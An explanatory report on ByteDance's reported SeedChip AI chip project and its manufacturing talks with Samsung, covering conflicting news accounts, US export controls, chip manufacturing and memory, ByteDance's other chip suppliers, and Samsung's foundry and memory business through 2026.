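# Samsung, ByteDance's SeedChip and US Export Controls

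## The February 2026 reports and the background needed to read them

On 11 February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was developing its own AI chip and was in talks with Samsung Electronics of South Korea to manufacture it. The project's reported codename is SeedChip. ByteDance called the information inaccurate and Samsung declined to comment. The United States restricts the supply of advanced AI chips to China, and its restrictions can cover chips that a Korean company makes in Korea. Whether they would cover SeedChip depends on technical details that neither company has published.

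Most of the coverage that followed goes back to a single article, *Exclusive-ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). It relied on four unnamed people, who did not all address the same points.

| Claim | People behind it |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks with Samsung to manufacture it | Two |
| ByteDance aims to receive sample chips by the end of March 2026 | The same two |
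| It plans to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026, for running AI models | Two: one of the first pair and a third person |
| It wants to raise production gradually to as many as 350,000 | One |
| The talks include access to scarce memory chips | One |
| It plans to spend over 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) on AI procurement in 2026 | One |

The fourth person spoke only about a staff meeting in January, where ByteDance executive Zhao Qi conceded that the company's AI models lagged behind those of leaders such as OpenAI.

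The March date is odd if the talks were at an early stage. A factory usually needs months to turn the finished design of an advanced chip into working samples. If ByteDance expected samples by the end of March, some manufacturer probably already had the design when the article appeared, and the talks may have been more about volume and memory than about a first order. Reuters did not report this; it is an inference from ordinary manufacturing times.

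The budget figure caused the most confusion. According to Mo and colleagues, more than half of the 160 billion yuan would go to Nvidia chips, including the H200, and in-house chip development combined. Their source did not say how much would go to each. Bork wrote in *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung* that around half of the money would finance in-house chip development, while asiabits assigned more than half to Nvidia hardware. The two versions cannot both be right, and the Reuters article supports neither.

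The Financial Times had already reported the total in December 2025. Citing two people, it described a plan for 160 billion yuan of capital spending in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* adds, from the same story, that about 85 billion yuan was planned for AI processors. That is 53% of the total, which fits "more than half", but SeedChip's own share remains unknown.

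### The denial

A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters that the information about the company's in-house chip project was inaccurate, and did not elaborate. That statement would be true if there were no project, if the project existed but one production figure was wrong, or if ByteDance was talking to a different manufacturer. Reuters paraphrased the statement, so readers can't use its exact wording to tell which of these was meant.

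Other outlets disagreed about what ByteDance had denied. The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* says the company denied the chip project, while City AM's *Tiktok parent Bytedance joins race to build in-house AI chips* says it disputed only "some information". Later news counts against the broader reading. In November, TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that a ByteDance AI chip had gone to a manufacturer for first production during the year and had performed below expectations. But TechNode named neither SeedChip nor Samsung, so the talks with Samsung remain about as uncertain as they were in February.

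Samsung's refusal to comment is weak evidence of whether it was negotiating. Contract chipmakers seldom discuss their customers, and Samsung would have had reason to stay silent either way.

### Details that Reuters did not report

Mo and colleagues did not specify the chip's manufacturing process, performance or memory type. They also did not say in which country Samsung would make the chip or in which country ByteDance would take delivery. China is the obvious guess for delivery, but ByteDance is also building abroad. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a data centre in Finland.

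Other writers added details about the talks that Reuters had not reported. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, listed ByteDance among the companies attracted by Samsung's second-generation 2-nanometre (2 nm) process, but the Reuters article does not connect the talks with that process. Just before discussing the memory in the talks, Shaik also wrote that AI servers in general use HBM3 and HBM4, two generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechRound cited Shaik's site in its own passage on HBM3 and HBM4. City AM, Techstrong IT and asiabits all wrote that the negotiations covered HBM, but Reuters' source had mentioned only memory chips. HBM is a sensible guess because the most powerful AI processors generally use it, but no source for the talks has confirmed it.

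The 5 nm figure can be traced to an earlier project. In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with the US chip designer Broadcom on an AI processor that would comply with US trade restrictions and be manufactured by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The two companies had not yet reached a deal, according to a person who spoke to Fortune (2024). Sen (2026), in *China's ByteDance In Talks With Samsung To Manufacture AI Chips*, gave the 5 nm figure for that older project. Rallies' *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba* applied it to the Samsung project and described the talks as a pact. Engineers have to redo much of a chip's physical layout to move it from one manufacturer's process to another's, so even a finished 5 nm design for TSMC would not show which process Samsung was going to use.

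The coverage also contained smaller embellishments. Bork wrote that ByteDance was ordering the 100,000 chips, Techstrong IT called the negotiations advanced and presented the 350,000 as an annual figure, and Shaik gave that figure as 356,000.

### From design to data centre

A company can design chips without owning a factory. Its engineers describe in software what the circuits should do, then turn that description into a layout, which maps billions of transistors (tiny switches) and the wires between them. They send the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for outside designers, in a step called tape-out. In US export rules, the term for a foundry is "front-end fabricator". Samsung runs a foundry business alongside its better-known memory business.

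The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer carries many copies of the design and is then sawn into dies, each a single piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. A foundry offers several processes, or generations of manufacturing technique, with names such as 5 nm and 2 nm. The names once referred to a physical length in nanometres but are now little more than labels. A lower number generally means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each calculation. SeedChip would presumably need one of the newer processes. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* carries a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce, which expects the AI chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and others to be a main source of demand for 5/4 nm and more advanced processes. However, the newer processes span several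 generations, and the forecast concerns American companies that face no US restriction on what they may order.

The designer tests the first dies as samples. If they contain faults or run too slowly, it may have to revise the layout and pay for another tape-out. An order for 100,000 chips makes sense only after testing, so ByteDance's reported timetable was tight. Samples at the end of March would leave nine months for testing, volume manufacturing and assembly.

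A die must be packaged before it can be used in a server. Packaging mounts it on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals in and out, often with other dies or memory beside it. The foundry may do this itself or send the dies to a specialist, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company). Shortages at this stage can delay otherwise finished chips. Wang (2026) reported in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030, in competition with Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, the Chinese chip designer Hygon and the large OSATs. Server makers then fit the packaged chips to circuit boards, which go into a data centre. A die may cross several borders on the way, and each crossing can raise a separate export-law question.

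### Inference and memory

SeedChip is reportedly an inference chip. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, by running enormous amounts of data through the model, typically on thousands of processors that constantly exchange results. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the processor uses them to answer a question or generate a video. ByteDance performs inference every time someone uses its chatbot or video products.

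A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, roughly a word or part of a word each. To produce one token for one user, a processor has to read essentially all the weights of a conventional model from memory. The arithmetic itself takes comparatively little time, so the speed of the memory sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Eight ordinary server memory modules, at about 50 gigabytes per second each, deliver 400 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a model whose weights fill 70 gigabytes could generate fewer than six tokens per second (400 ÷ 70). This example is illustrative and assumes nothing about SeedChip. HBM is much faster because manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. Samsung's HBM3E puts twelve memory dies on a base die and reaches 1,250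 gigabytes per second, according to TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025). Four such stacks would supply 5,000 gigabytes per second and raise the limit to about 71 tokens per second.

When many people use a model at once, the processor can read the weights once and apply them to many conversations together, so its computing power starts to matter as much as its memory. Reading a long question also takes much more computation than writing a short answer. This may partly explain why practitioners disagree about how demanding inference is. Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese company ModelBest, said in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* that inference places lighter demands than training on the links between chips and on memory bandwidth. There is little dispute about the links, since an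 inference job can often run on one chip or a handful. Whether inference also demands less bandwidth depends on the model and on how many users share the processor.

An inference chip can also work without HBM. Nvidia's L40, which data centres use for inference, has the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, and some designers keep the weights in memory on the die. A buyer who gives up HBM usually accepts slower answers or smaller models, or spreads a model over more chips. So the term "inference chip" in the Reuters article does not establish which memory ByteDance wanted from Samsung, or how much computing power the chip was meant to have.

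### Export controls and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for US export controls on chips. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly govern trade in "dual-use" goods, software and technology, those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR can apply to goods that never enter the United States if a manufacturer abroad used US technology or equipment to make them.

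Whether a shipment needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS classifies items using a control list that gives each entry a code and a technical definition. Advanced AI chips and HBM share the entry 3A090. Without SeedChip's specifications, nobody outside the two companies can say whether the chip falls under that entry, so an invented process or memory type seriously misleads the public about the deal.

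An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. The company that wants to ship the goods applies, describing the items, the quantity and the recipient. BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. For many kinds of item and destination, BIS publishes in advance how it will treat applications. One such policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve.

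The conditions on an export license can hold up a sale even when the government is willing to approve it. According to a person cited in LexisNexis' *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, Washington was willing to license the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to ByteDance. There was still no sale, because Nvidia had not accepted a requirement to vet its customers, which the government wanted in order to keep the chips from China's military.

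Samsung operates factories in China that use American chipmaking machines. For some years it was on a BIS list of "validated end-users", so it could bring in such machines without case-by-case licensing reviews. Jie (2025), in *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout*, reported that the Commerce Department removed Samsung from the list in 2025. Samsung therefore has reasons well beyond one customer's order to stay on good terms with BIS.

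## ByteDance's chip project and its other suppliers, 2019 to 2026

ByteDance had been working on AI chips for years before its talks with Samsung were reported. LatePost dates the company's AI chip team to 2019, according to TechNode's English summary of LatePost's November 2026 report. A February Reuters article, which also ran on Aaj TV as *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (2026), traces the effort back to at least 2022, when ByteDance began hiring chip staff in earnest. Both dates can be right, since a few engineers can study designs for years before a company hires everyone it needs to finish an advanced processor.

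Shi Yunfeng, who joined ByteDance in 2018, led the AI chip team and a second team working on data processing units, which handle networking and storage so that a server's main processor doesn't have to. Shi reported to Yang Zhenyuan, the head of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. The codename SeedChip presumably comes from Seed, a separate group that ByteDance founded in 2023 to develop AI models.

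LatePost described the team's project as an accelerator modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). An accelerator takes over heavy arithmetic from a server's main processor, and in AI that mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's processors can also do this, but they handle a wider range of work than a TPU. A TPU's core is a grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass data to a neighbour. In a grid 128 units wide, the chip can read a number from memory once and use it in 128 multiplications. This saves a lot of power on suitable work, because fetching a number from memory usually takes far more energy than multiplying it. ByteDance wanted better performance and power efficiency on its own AI workloads, which are probably large and repetitive enough to justify a specialised chip.

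### Broadcom and TSMC, 2024

ByteDance was reportedly developing a chip with Broadcom for TSMC to manufacture. It was to be an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), according to two people cited in Reuters' *China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* (2024). An ASIC is built for one kind of work, often for one customer. ByteDance had done business with Broadcom since at least 2022 and stood to save money by using an existing supplier. TSMC was unlikely to start manufacturing the chip in 2024, according to OODA Loop's summary of the report.

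A Bloomberg story from the same day, published in Fortune as *TikTok owner ByteDance talks with US tech firm Broadcom* (2024), described only talks. Its source said Broadcom already supplied an older 7 nm AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. If so, ByteDance had some experience of running AI work on non-Nvidia hardware well before the talks with Samsung.

ByteDance told the news outlet Yicai that the Reuters report was false (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*). This denial helps somewhat in interpreting the similar one of February 2026. Two news organisations had described contacts with Broadcom, so ByteDance probably did not mean that nothing was going on. It may have objected to the claim that the two companies were already working together when they were only talking. But the public record doesn't establish that TSMC ever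 made the chip, so ByteDance may also have been right that there was no joint project.

TweakTown's *TikTok parent company ByteDance to have 2 custom AI chips* dated the TSMC plan to 2026, with two chips on the 5 nm process. It also said that ByteDance's engineers relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to build their own software platform for the new hardware. This work can take as long as designing the chip, and a processor with poor software may reach only a fraction of its theoretical speed.

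### The Samsung talks and the chip that fell short

By February 2026, the manufacturer named in news reports was Samsung, and ByteDance hoped to receive sample chips by the end of March. Neither company has published a contract since. There also seem to be no reports that samples arrived, that Samsung signed or that the talks broke down, although a short item in the Korean or Chinese trade press could easily have been missed.

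LatePost's November report of a disappointing chip is the closest thing to an outcome. TechNode identified the chip as the TPU-style accelerator and said the team was developing a successor. It also reported that Shi had submitted a resignation and was handing over to others. It gave no reason for the resignation, and the timing is not evidence that the disappointing chip caused it.

TechNode's summary names neither SeedChip nor any foundry, so treating the two chips as one is an inference. It is plausible because both are AI accelerators and ByteDance apparently expected the first examples of both in the same year. LatePost also seems to have described a single main accelerator project, and a company with no AI chip on the market would be unlikely to pay for two very similar ones.

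The dates don't quite match, though. Wafers for an advanced chip generally spend three months or more in the factory, so samples at the end of March would normally imply a tape-out in 2025, but TechNode put it in 2026. Both accounts could just about be right if the order was rushed in early January or the samples were delayed. The difference may also come from translation, because LatePost publishes in Chinese and the usual Chinese word for tape-out, *liupian*, often covers the whole trial production run as well as the handover of the design. A chip that went to the foundry in late 2025 and came back in the spring could then count as a 2026 tape-out.

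The chip that disappointed ByteDance may have been made by TSMC, the intended foundry for ByteDance's project with Broadcom. Broadcom has helped Google develop its TPUs for years, so a TPU-style accelerator would have been a natural product of that project, and TweakTown also dated the TSMC chips to 2026. Alternatively, ByteDance may have started the design with Broadcom and later taken it to Samsung, in which case all of these reports describe one long project. The published evidence is too thin to choose confidently between these versions.

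It is also unclear how bad the result was, because TechNode gave no figures and "performance" could mean raw speed, speed for a given amount of electricity, or the share of the chip's theoretical speed that ByteDance's software managed to use. Programmers can often improve that share after the chip is made. If the chip was SeedChip, the plan to produce at least 100,000 in 2026 looks doubtful, since ByteDance would have had little reason to order a disappointing chip in bulk while its engineers were working on a replacement. ByteDance could also choose its foundry again for the successor, so Samsung could lose the work or win it for the first time.

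### Other chips of ByteDance's own design

ByteDance was developing several chips in 2026, so a report about "ByteDance's chip" could refer to any of them. On 29 May The Information reported on an inference chip with a structure similar to the language processing units of the US designer Groq. Groq is one of the designers that keep a model's weights on the die instead of in HBM, which limits how much each chip can hold. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights would need more than 300 chips (70,000 ÷ 230 ≈ 304).

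Better memory could bring that number down. Three people told The Information that ByteDance was working closely with InnoStar Semiconductor, a Shanghai start-up, on how to integrate InnoStar's memory technology into the new chip. ByteDance has also bought a stake in InnoStar, according to corporate records cited in Osawa's *TikTok Owner Boosts China Ties, Invests in State-Backed Chip Firm*. If the design works, ByteDance would depend less on the scarce memory that reportedly made a deal with Samsung attractive. This chip is unlikely to be SeedChip, because The Information called it new in late May, two months after SeedChip's samples were due.

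ByteDance is also designing a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a server's software while accelerators do the heavy arithmetic. Wency Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that the company aimed to finish the design by early 2027 and begin mass production in the second half of the year. One source said that tape-out might come sooner because the need was urgent. Demand for CPUs has grown with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Between uses of the model, an agent may search files, run code and call other services, and much of that work runs on the CPU.

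Accounts of the CPU's progress differ. According to techsoda1's *ByteDance傳推進自研CPU與高通AI晶片合作,擴大AI基礎設施布局*, development was still at an early stage, and ByteDance was evaluating two instruction sets, the basic commands that software uses to control a processor. One belongs to the British company Arm, and the other, RISC-V, is open for anyone to use. One of Wency Chen's sources said that an early version of the CPU had been in use inside ByteDance since late 2025. Both accounts could be true if ByteDance already had a modest first version and had only begun to plan the next. The commercial motive is clearer. According to techsoda1, Intel and AMD had raised their quarterly CPU prices by 10% to 35% in recent months, and Intel had warned Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months for server CPUs.

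### Qualcomm and MediaTek

Reports link the US company Qualcomm, best known for smartphone chips, to this CPU, and earlier, separate reports link it to custom AI chips (ASICs). Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 26 May that Qualcomm had reached a deal to supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs for its AI agent software. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* added that ByteDance would also use Qualcomm to take a design of its own into production.

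Four weeks later Reuters published a less definite account. According to the summary in Constantin (2026), *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, the companies were discussing custom design services but had signed nothing, and it was unclear whether the talks would lead to a finished design. Some of the chips would use technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in fast connections between chips, which Qualcomm had bought for about $2.4 billion. One source mentioned video processing units, with mass production planned for the end of 2026. RYT9's Thai summary of the report, *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), said ByteDance might be considering other partners.

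The two accounts are partly compatible. Bloomberg's deal was mainly for the supply of chips, while Reuters described a design service, and a company can agree to one while still negotiating the other. But Bloomberg's report also covered help with ByteDance's own design, and on that point the accounts seem to conflict. Reuters' report is later and cites four people, three of whom stressed that the outcome was uncertain, so it is safer to treat the design work as unsettled as of late June.

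Wency Chen's article on the CPU appeared five days later. It described Qualcomm as a collaborator that would speed up development and help ByteDance secure foundry capacity. The CPU was not due for mass production until the second half of 2027, whereas the source on video processors expected them by the end of 2026, so these are different chips.

A large customer such as Qualcomm can reserve foundry capacity that a newcomer would struggle to get, and ByteDance would have needed that help less if Samsung had already promised it plenty. Still, the CPU is a different product with a later schedule, and ByteDance may simply have wanted a second source. The reported purchase of millions of ASICs from Qualcomm is also hard to compare with the figure of 350,000 accelerators for SeedChip, because an ASIC can be a small, cheap part and nobody has published the computing power of either chip.

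According to Bloomberg, as reported by Quartz (2026), the deal appeared to fit within US export controls, and manufacturers such as TSMC would face no regulatory risk as long as the chips stayed under the permitted performance limits. That is a major condition, and for chips made by a foundry, US rules also depend on who designed them.

ByteDance was still looking for suppliers in October. According to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), Bloomberg reported that month that the company was in advanced talks with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that, like Qualcomm, has its roots in smartphones. The deal might make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's ASIC business, after Google. The companies had not completed the agreement, and the volume under discussion was not public. Neither Qualcomm nor MediaTek manufactures advanced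 processors itself, so either could in principle have Samsung make ByteDance's chips. ByteDance might therefore get Samsung-made chips without ever signing a contract with Samsung.

### Chinese processors and the substrate shortage

ByteDance has also bought AI processors from Chinese designers. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 18 June that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, at a favourable price. Liu's two sources also said ByteDance was talking to a few other domestic chipmakers. A week later, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Charlene Chen, 2026) described a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar. The two reports may describe the same purchase, or the plan may have included chips that ByteDance had not yet ordered.

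Fifty thousand chips would be half of SeedChip's minimum target for 2026, and they were for the same kind of work. Liu placed Iluvatar in a second tier of Chinese AI chip companies, below Huawei and Cambricon and alongside Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame. ByteDance's willingness to buy from Iluvatar suggests that it needed inference capacity quickly and could not get enough from its preferred suppliers, though Liu also noted that Beijing was pressing for wider use of domestic chips. Sales of Nvidia's H200 had meanwhile run into licensing conditions.

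Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reported on 7 December that ByteDance had completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, so ByteDance's engineers have evidently learned to use domestic chips for more than simple inference. This weakens the case for SeedChip a little, since the company now has a workable domestic alternative, but it doesn't show whether those chips are cheap or plentiful enough to replace imports.

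All of these processors need packaging substrates, which were scarce in September. A substrate for a large AI processor has many thin layers of wiring and must stay almost perfectly flat as it heats up, so few factories can make one. Wang's supply-chain sources said competition for capacity was intensifying even as the industry rushed to expand.

The 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030 that Wang reported is more than the roughly 85 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on all AI processors in 2026. That is surprisingly large, because the substrate normally accounts for only a small part of a processor's cost. Either ByteDance expects to need an enormous number of chips by 2030, or the figure covers more than substrates, perhaps including other packaging work or advance payments for new factories. In either case, ByteDance appears to be planning for large volumes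 of chips that it will have to get packaged itself, since a company that bought only finished processors would leave the substrates to its suppliers.

### Alibaba and Baidu

ByteDance's main Chinese rivals were further along in developing chips when the Samsung talks became public. Alibaba had unveiled its Zhenwu chip for large-scale AI workloads in January 2026. Baidu was already selling chips to other companies and planned to list its chip unit, Kunlunxin, on the stock market. ByteDance had yet to launch a chip, according to Aaj TV. By November, Alibaba's chip unit was also seeking a listing, according to a TechNode headline.

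ByteDance has so far designed chips for its own data centres, so it has not had to announce products or publish figures as a chip business seeking outside customers and shareholders would. Wency Chen wrote that it had never publicly disclosed its progress. It may therefore be less far behind than it looks, particularly if the early CPU has been running since 2025. But according to LatePost, the team had worked for about seven years by the time its AI accelerator reached tape-out, and the result still disappointed the company.

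## What Samsung could supply: chipmaking, packaging and memory

AI processor designers usually buy chipmaking, memory and packaging from several suppliers. Samsung is unusual in selling all three. TSMC, the largest foundry, doesn't sell memory, and Samsung's main rivals in memory, SK Hynix and Micron, don't manufacture advanced processors for other companies. ByteDance could in principle have bought a nearly complete AI processor from Samsung. In early 2026, Samsung's foundry needed customers, while its memory was in very short supply.

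### The 4 nm and 2 nm processes

DIGITIMES's *Samsung Foundry comeback takes shape* lists four versions of Samsung's 4 nm process: SF4E, which entered mass production in late 2021, followed by SF4, SF4P and SF4X. Samsung launched SF4X in 2025 for high-performance computing, and Groq chose it for its next inference processors. SF4X would be a natural choice for SeedChip too, though this is a guess.

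Samsung began mass production of the first generation of its newer 2 nm family in the last quarter of 2025 and uses it for its own phone processor, the Exynos 2600. It planned to start the second generation in the second half of 2026 and the third in 2027. Shaik's article on the talks connected the second generation with ByteDance. Samsung's schedule makes that generation an unlikely choice for samples due in March 2026, though a possible one, because foundries process trial wafers well before mass production.

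A foundry's yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. SemiMedia's *Samsung’s 4nm recovery secures over US$100 million AI chip order* (2025) cites industry sources who put Samsung's 4 nm yield at roughly 60% to 70%. DIGITIMES put the first-generation 2 nm yield above 50%. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, which relays a Korea Herald report, put the 2 nm yield above 60% in the first quarter of 2026, still below the 70% or so that full mass production usually needs to be economical. None of these figures comes from Samsung.

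They also mean little without the size of the die. A defect can ruin the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random, then roughly:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Under this formula, the yield of a die four times as large is the smaller die's yield raised to the fourth power. If 60% of phone processors measuring 100 square millimetres worked, only about 13% of AI processors measuring 400 square millimetres made on the same process would be free of defects (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Designers can rescue many of the others by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, so the usable share would be higher. Still, the 2 nm figure from DIGITIMES comes from Exynos production, so ByteDance could have learned little from it about the yield of a large data-centre chip.

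### A foundry short of orders

Samsung had lost important orders to TSMC because of poor yields at 4 nm and 3 nm. The foundry had been losing billions of dollars every year since 2022, according to Farooqui (2026) in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*. Samsung does not publish the foundry's profit separately, so these figures are outside estimates. DIGITIMES cited an estimated operating loss of about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) for the first quarter of 2026, when Reuters reported the talks with ByteDance.

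A foundry pays for its buildings and machines whether or not it uses them, so an extra order can reduce its losses even at a modest price, as long as that price exceeds the cost of materials and other running costs of making the chips. SemiMedia suggested in December 2025 that Samsung might price 4 nm wafers competitively for this reason.

Samsung probably had some spare advanced capacity when the talks became public in February, but not much, and it was filling up. DIGITIMES reported that month that industry executives expected the foundry to use more than 80% of its capacity in the first half of the year, mainly because of demand for older processes. The newest lines may therefore have been less full than the average. In its first-quarter results, published on 30 April, Samsung (2026) said it planned to reach full use of its advanced lines in the second quarter, which implies that they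 had not been full before. On the same day, however, a foundry executive said that use of those lines had already reached its highest level.

### Joining processor and memory

If SeedChip uses HBM, thousands of very fine wires will have to connect the memory to the processor. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. The wiring on an ordinary packaging substrate is too coarse for this, so packagers commonly add an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries only wiring. They bond the processor and the memory stacks side by side onto the interposer, then mount the assembly on a substrate. Samsung calls its version I-Cube.

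The companies have to test the parts carefully before packaging them, since one bad connection can spoil a good processor and several expensive memory stacks. When separate companies supply the processor, memory and packaging, they may disagree about whose part caused a failure, whereas a customer that buys everything from Samsung can hold one supplier responsible. Samsung is also on the US government's list of approved packagers, which matters for the foundry presumption.

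On 29 January, two weeks before the Reuters article, Samsung (2026) told investors that its foundry would offer customers logic, memory and advanced packaging together. But according to Digital Today, a Samsung executive expected this "turnkey" business to produce tangible results only over the medium to long term.

### Chinese customers before ByteDance

Samsung had already supplied such a combination to a Chinese internet company. In December 2019, Samsung and Baidu announced that Samsung would manufacture Baidu's Kunlun AI processor on a 14 nm process and use I-Cube to join it to an earlier generation of HBM. The companies said the chip could perform up to 260 trillion operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second. Kunlun is the closest known precedent for the reported SeedChip deal, and it shows that Samsung had the technical ability to do this kind of work.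 However, it predates US controls on advanced AI chips, so it doesn't show whether Samsung would be allowed to do the same work now.

Baidu may return to Samsung. DIGITIMES named it among the companies expected to use Samsung's 4 nm process family, alongside IBM, the US chip designer Ambarella and the South Korean start-ups Rebellions and HyperAccel, but did not identify Baidu's product or report a signed order.

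Samsung has also won orders from two Chinese makers of cryptocurrency-mining equipment, according to SemiMedia. These are weaker precedents because a mining chip needs no HBM and is easier to produce at a foundry that is still improving its yield. The chip repeats one simple calculation across many small, identical circuits, so a few faulty ones hardly matter.

Samsung's foundry also draws business from Chinese carmakers. Nio uses its 5 nm process for autonomous-driving chips, and BYD was discussing 4 nm and 2 nm orders in June, according to Beijing Bulletin. Digital Today reported that demand from Chinese and American clients had lifted the foundry's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. ByteDance would therefore have joined other Chinese customers, though an AI processor for data centres raises harder export-control questions than a mining or car chip.

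### Memory and the 2026 shortage

The "memory chips" in the Reuters article could have been almost any of Samsung's memory products. DDR5 is the ordinary working memory of a server. LPDDR was designed for phones and uses less electricity than DDR5. Samsung also sells low-power memory for AI servers on small modules called SOCAMM2. GDDR7 is used in graphics cards and some inference chips. Samsung's HBM range in 2026 included HBM3E and the newer HBM4. Samsung also makes NAND flash, which keeps its contents when the power is off and is used in solid-state drives.

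ByteDance's servers need DDR5 and drives whichever processors they use, so access to Samsung's memory could have been valuable even if SeedChip contained none of it. US rules restrict exports of ordinary memory to China much less tightly than exports of HBM.

Memory was already scarce when the talks became public. Prices of older types of DRAM had risen 40% to 50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026). Samsung expected its HBM sales to triple in 2026, and customers were asking for supply agreements covering 2027 and later.

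The results of Samsung's chip division give an idea of what happened next. The division includes the foundry but earns most of its money from memory. The figures come from Samsung's quarterly results and, for the third quarter of 2026, from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The margins are calculated from these figures.

| Quarter | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating profit (trillion won) | Margin |
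|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 44.0 | 16.4 | 37% |
| Q1 2026 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 66% |
| Q2 2026 | 127.5 | 89.2 | 70% |
| Q3 2026 | 147.1 | 106.5 | 72% |

Most of this growth came from higher prices. TrendForce reported that Samsung's DRAM shipments rose by a little over 10% in the second quarter and its NAND shipments by a low single-digit percentage. The division's revenue rose by 56%. Even if all its volumes had grown by 10%, the average price would have needed to rise by about 42% in three months (1.56 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.42). This estimate is rough because the division also sells other chips and was shifting towards more expensive memory.

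Samsung could not easily make more memory. New memory factories take years to build, and HBM is usually estimated to need roughly three times as much wafer area as the same amount of DDR5. S&P Global (2026) relayed a forecast that HBM4 sales would triple in the third quarter while total DRAM volume grew by only a mid-single-digit percentage. By September, Samsung was considering having another manufacturer produce some of its ordinary server memory, according to *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* (Farooqui, 2026). In its November quarterly report, Samsung said its memory lines were running for 100% of available hours, according to *Hours Full, Spare Bits Blank* (Sean, 2026).

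AI buyers had priority for this limited output. DIGITIMES wrote that much of SK Hynix's HBM capacity was tied to Nvidia, which left other chip companies more dependent on Samsung. Samsung concentrated on server products, which made up a record share of its memory revenue in the second quarter. ByteDance is a large server buyer, but it competed with American companies that could order HBM without the same export restrictions.

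### Trading memory for a foundry order

Customers can normally get memory by paying the going price, but in a severe shortage the supplier has to decide whose orders to fill. Samsung could promise ByteDance a share of its memory on condition that ByteDance also gave Samsung's foundry some work. Samsung wouldn't have to discount the memory, and it would lose only the chance to sell those chips to someone else at a similar price. In return, the foundry would get wafers to process on lines it was paying for anyway.

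ByteDance would have to accept drawbacks in exchange for the extra memory. It had planned for TSMC to manufacture the chip, and moving to Samsung could mean a new layout and more faulty dies. The move would make sense if the extra memory outweighed these drawbacks. A company that can't obtain enough memory may have to leave whole servers unfinished, so it could reasonably accept a somewhat worse or more expensive processor.

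The direct evidence that ByteDance reasoned this way comes from one person, who told Reuters that access to scarce memory made the deal particularly attractive. Six days later, Farooqui (2026) mentioned speculation in South Korea that ByteDance wanted Samsung's foundry only to secure memory. This speculation goes further than Reuters' source did, and the Korean commentators may have been building on the Reuters article.

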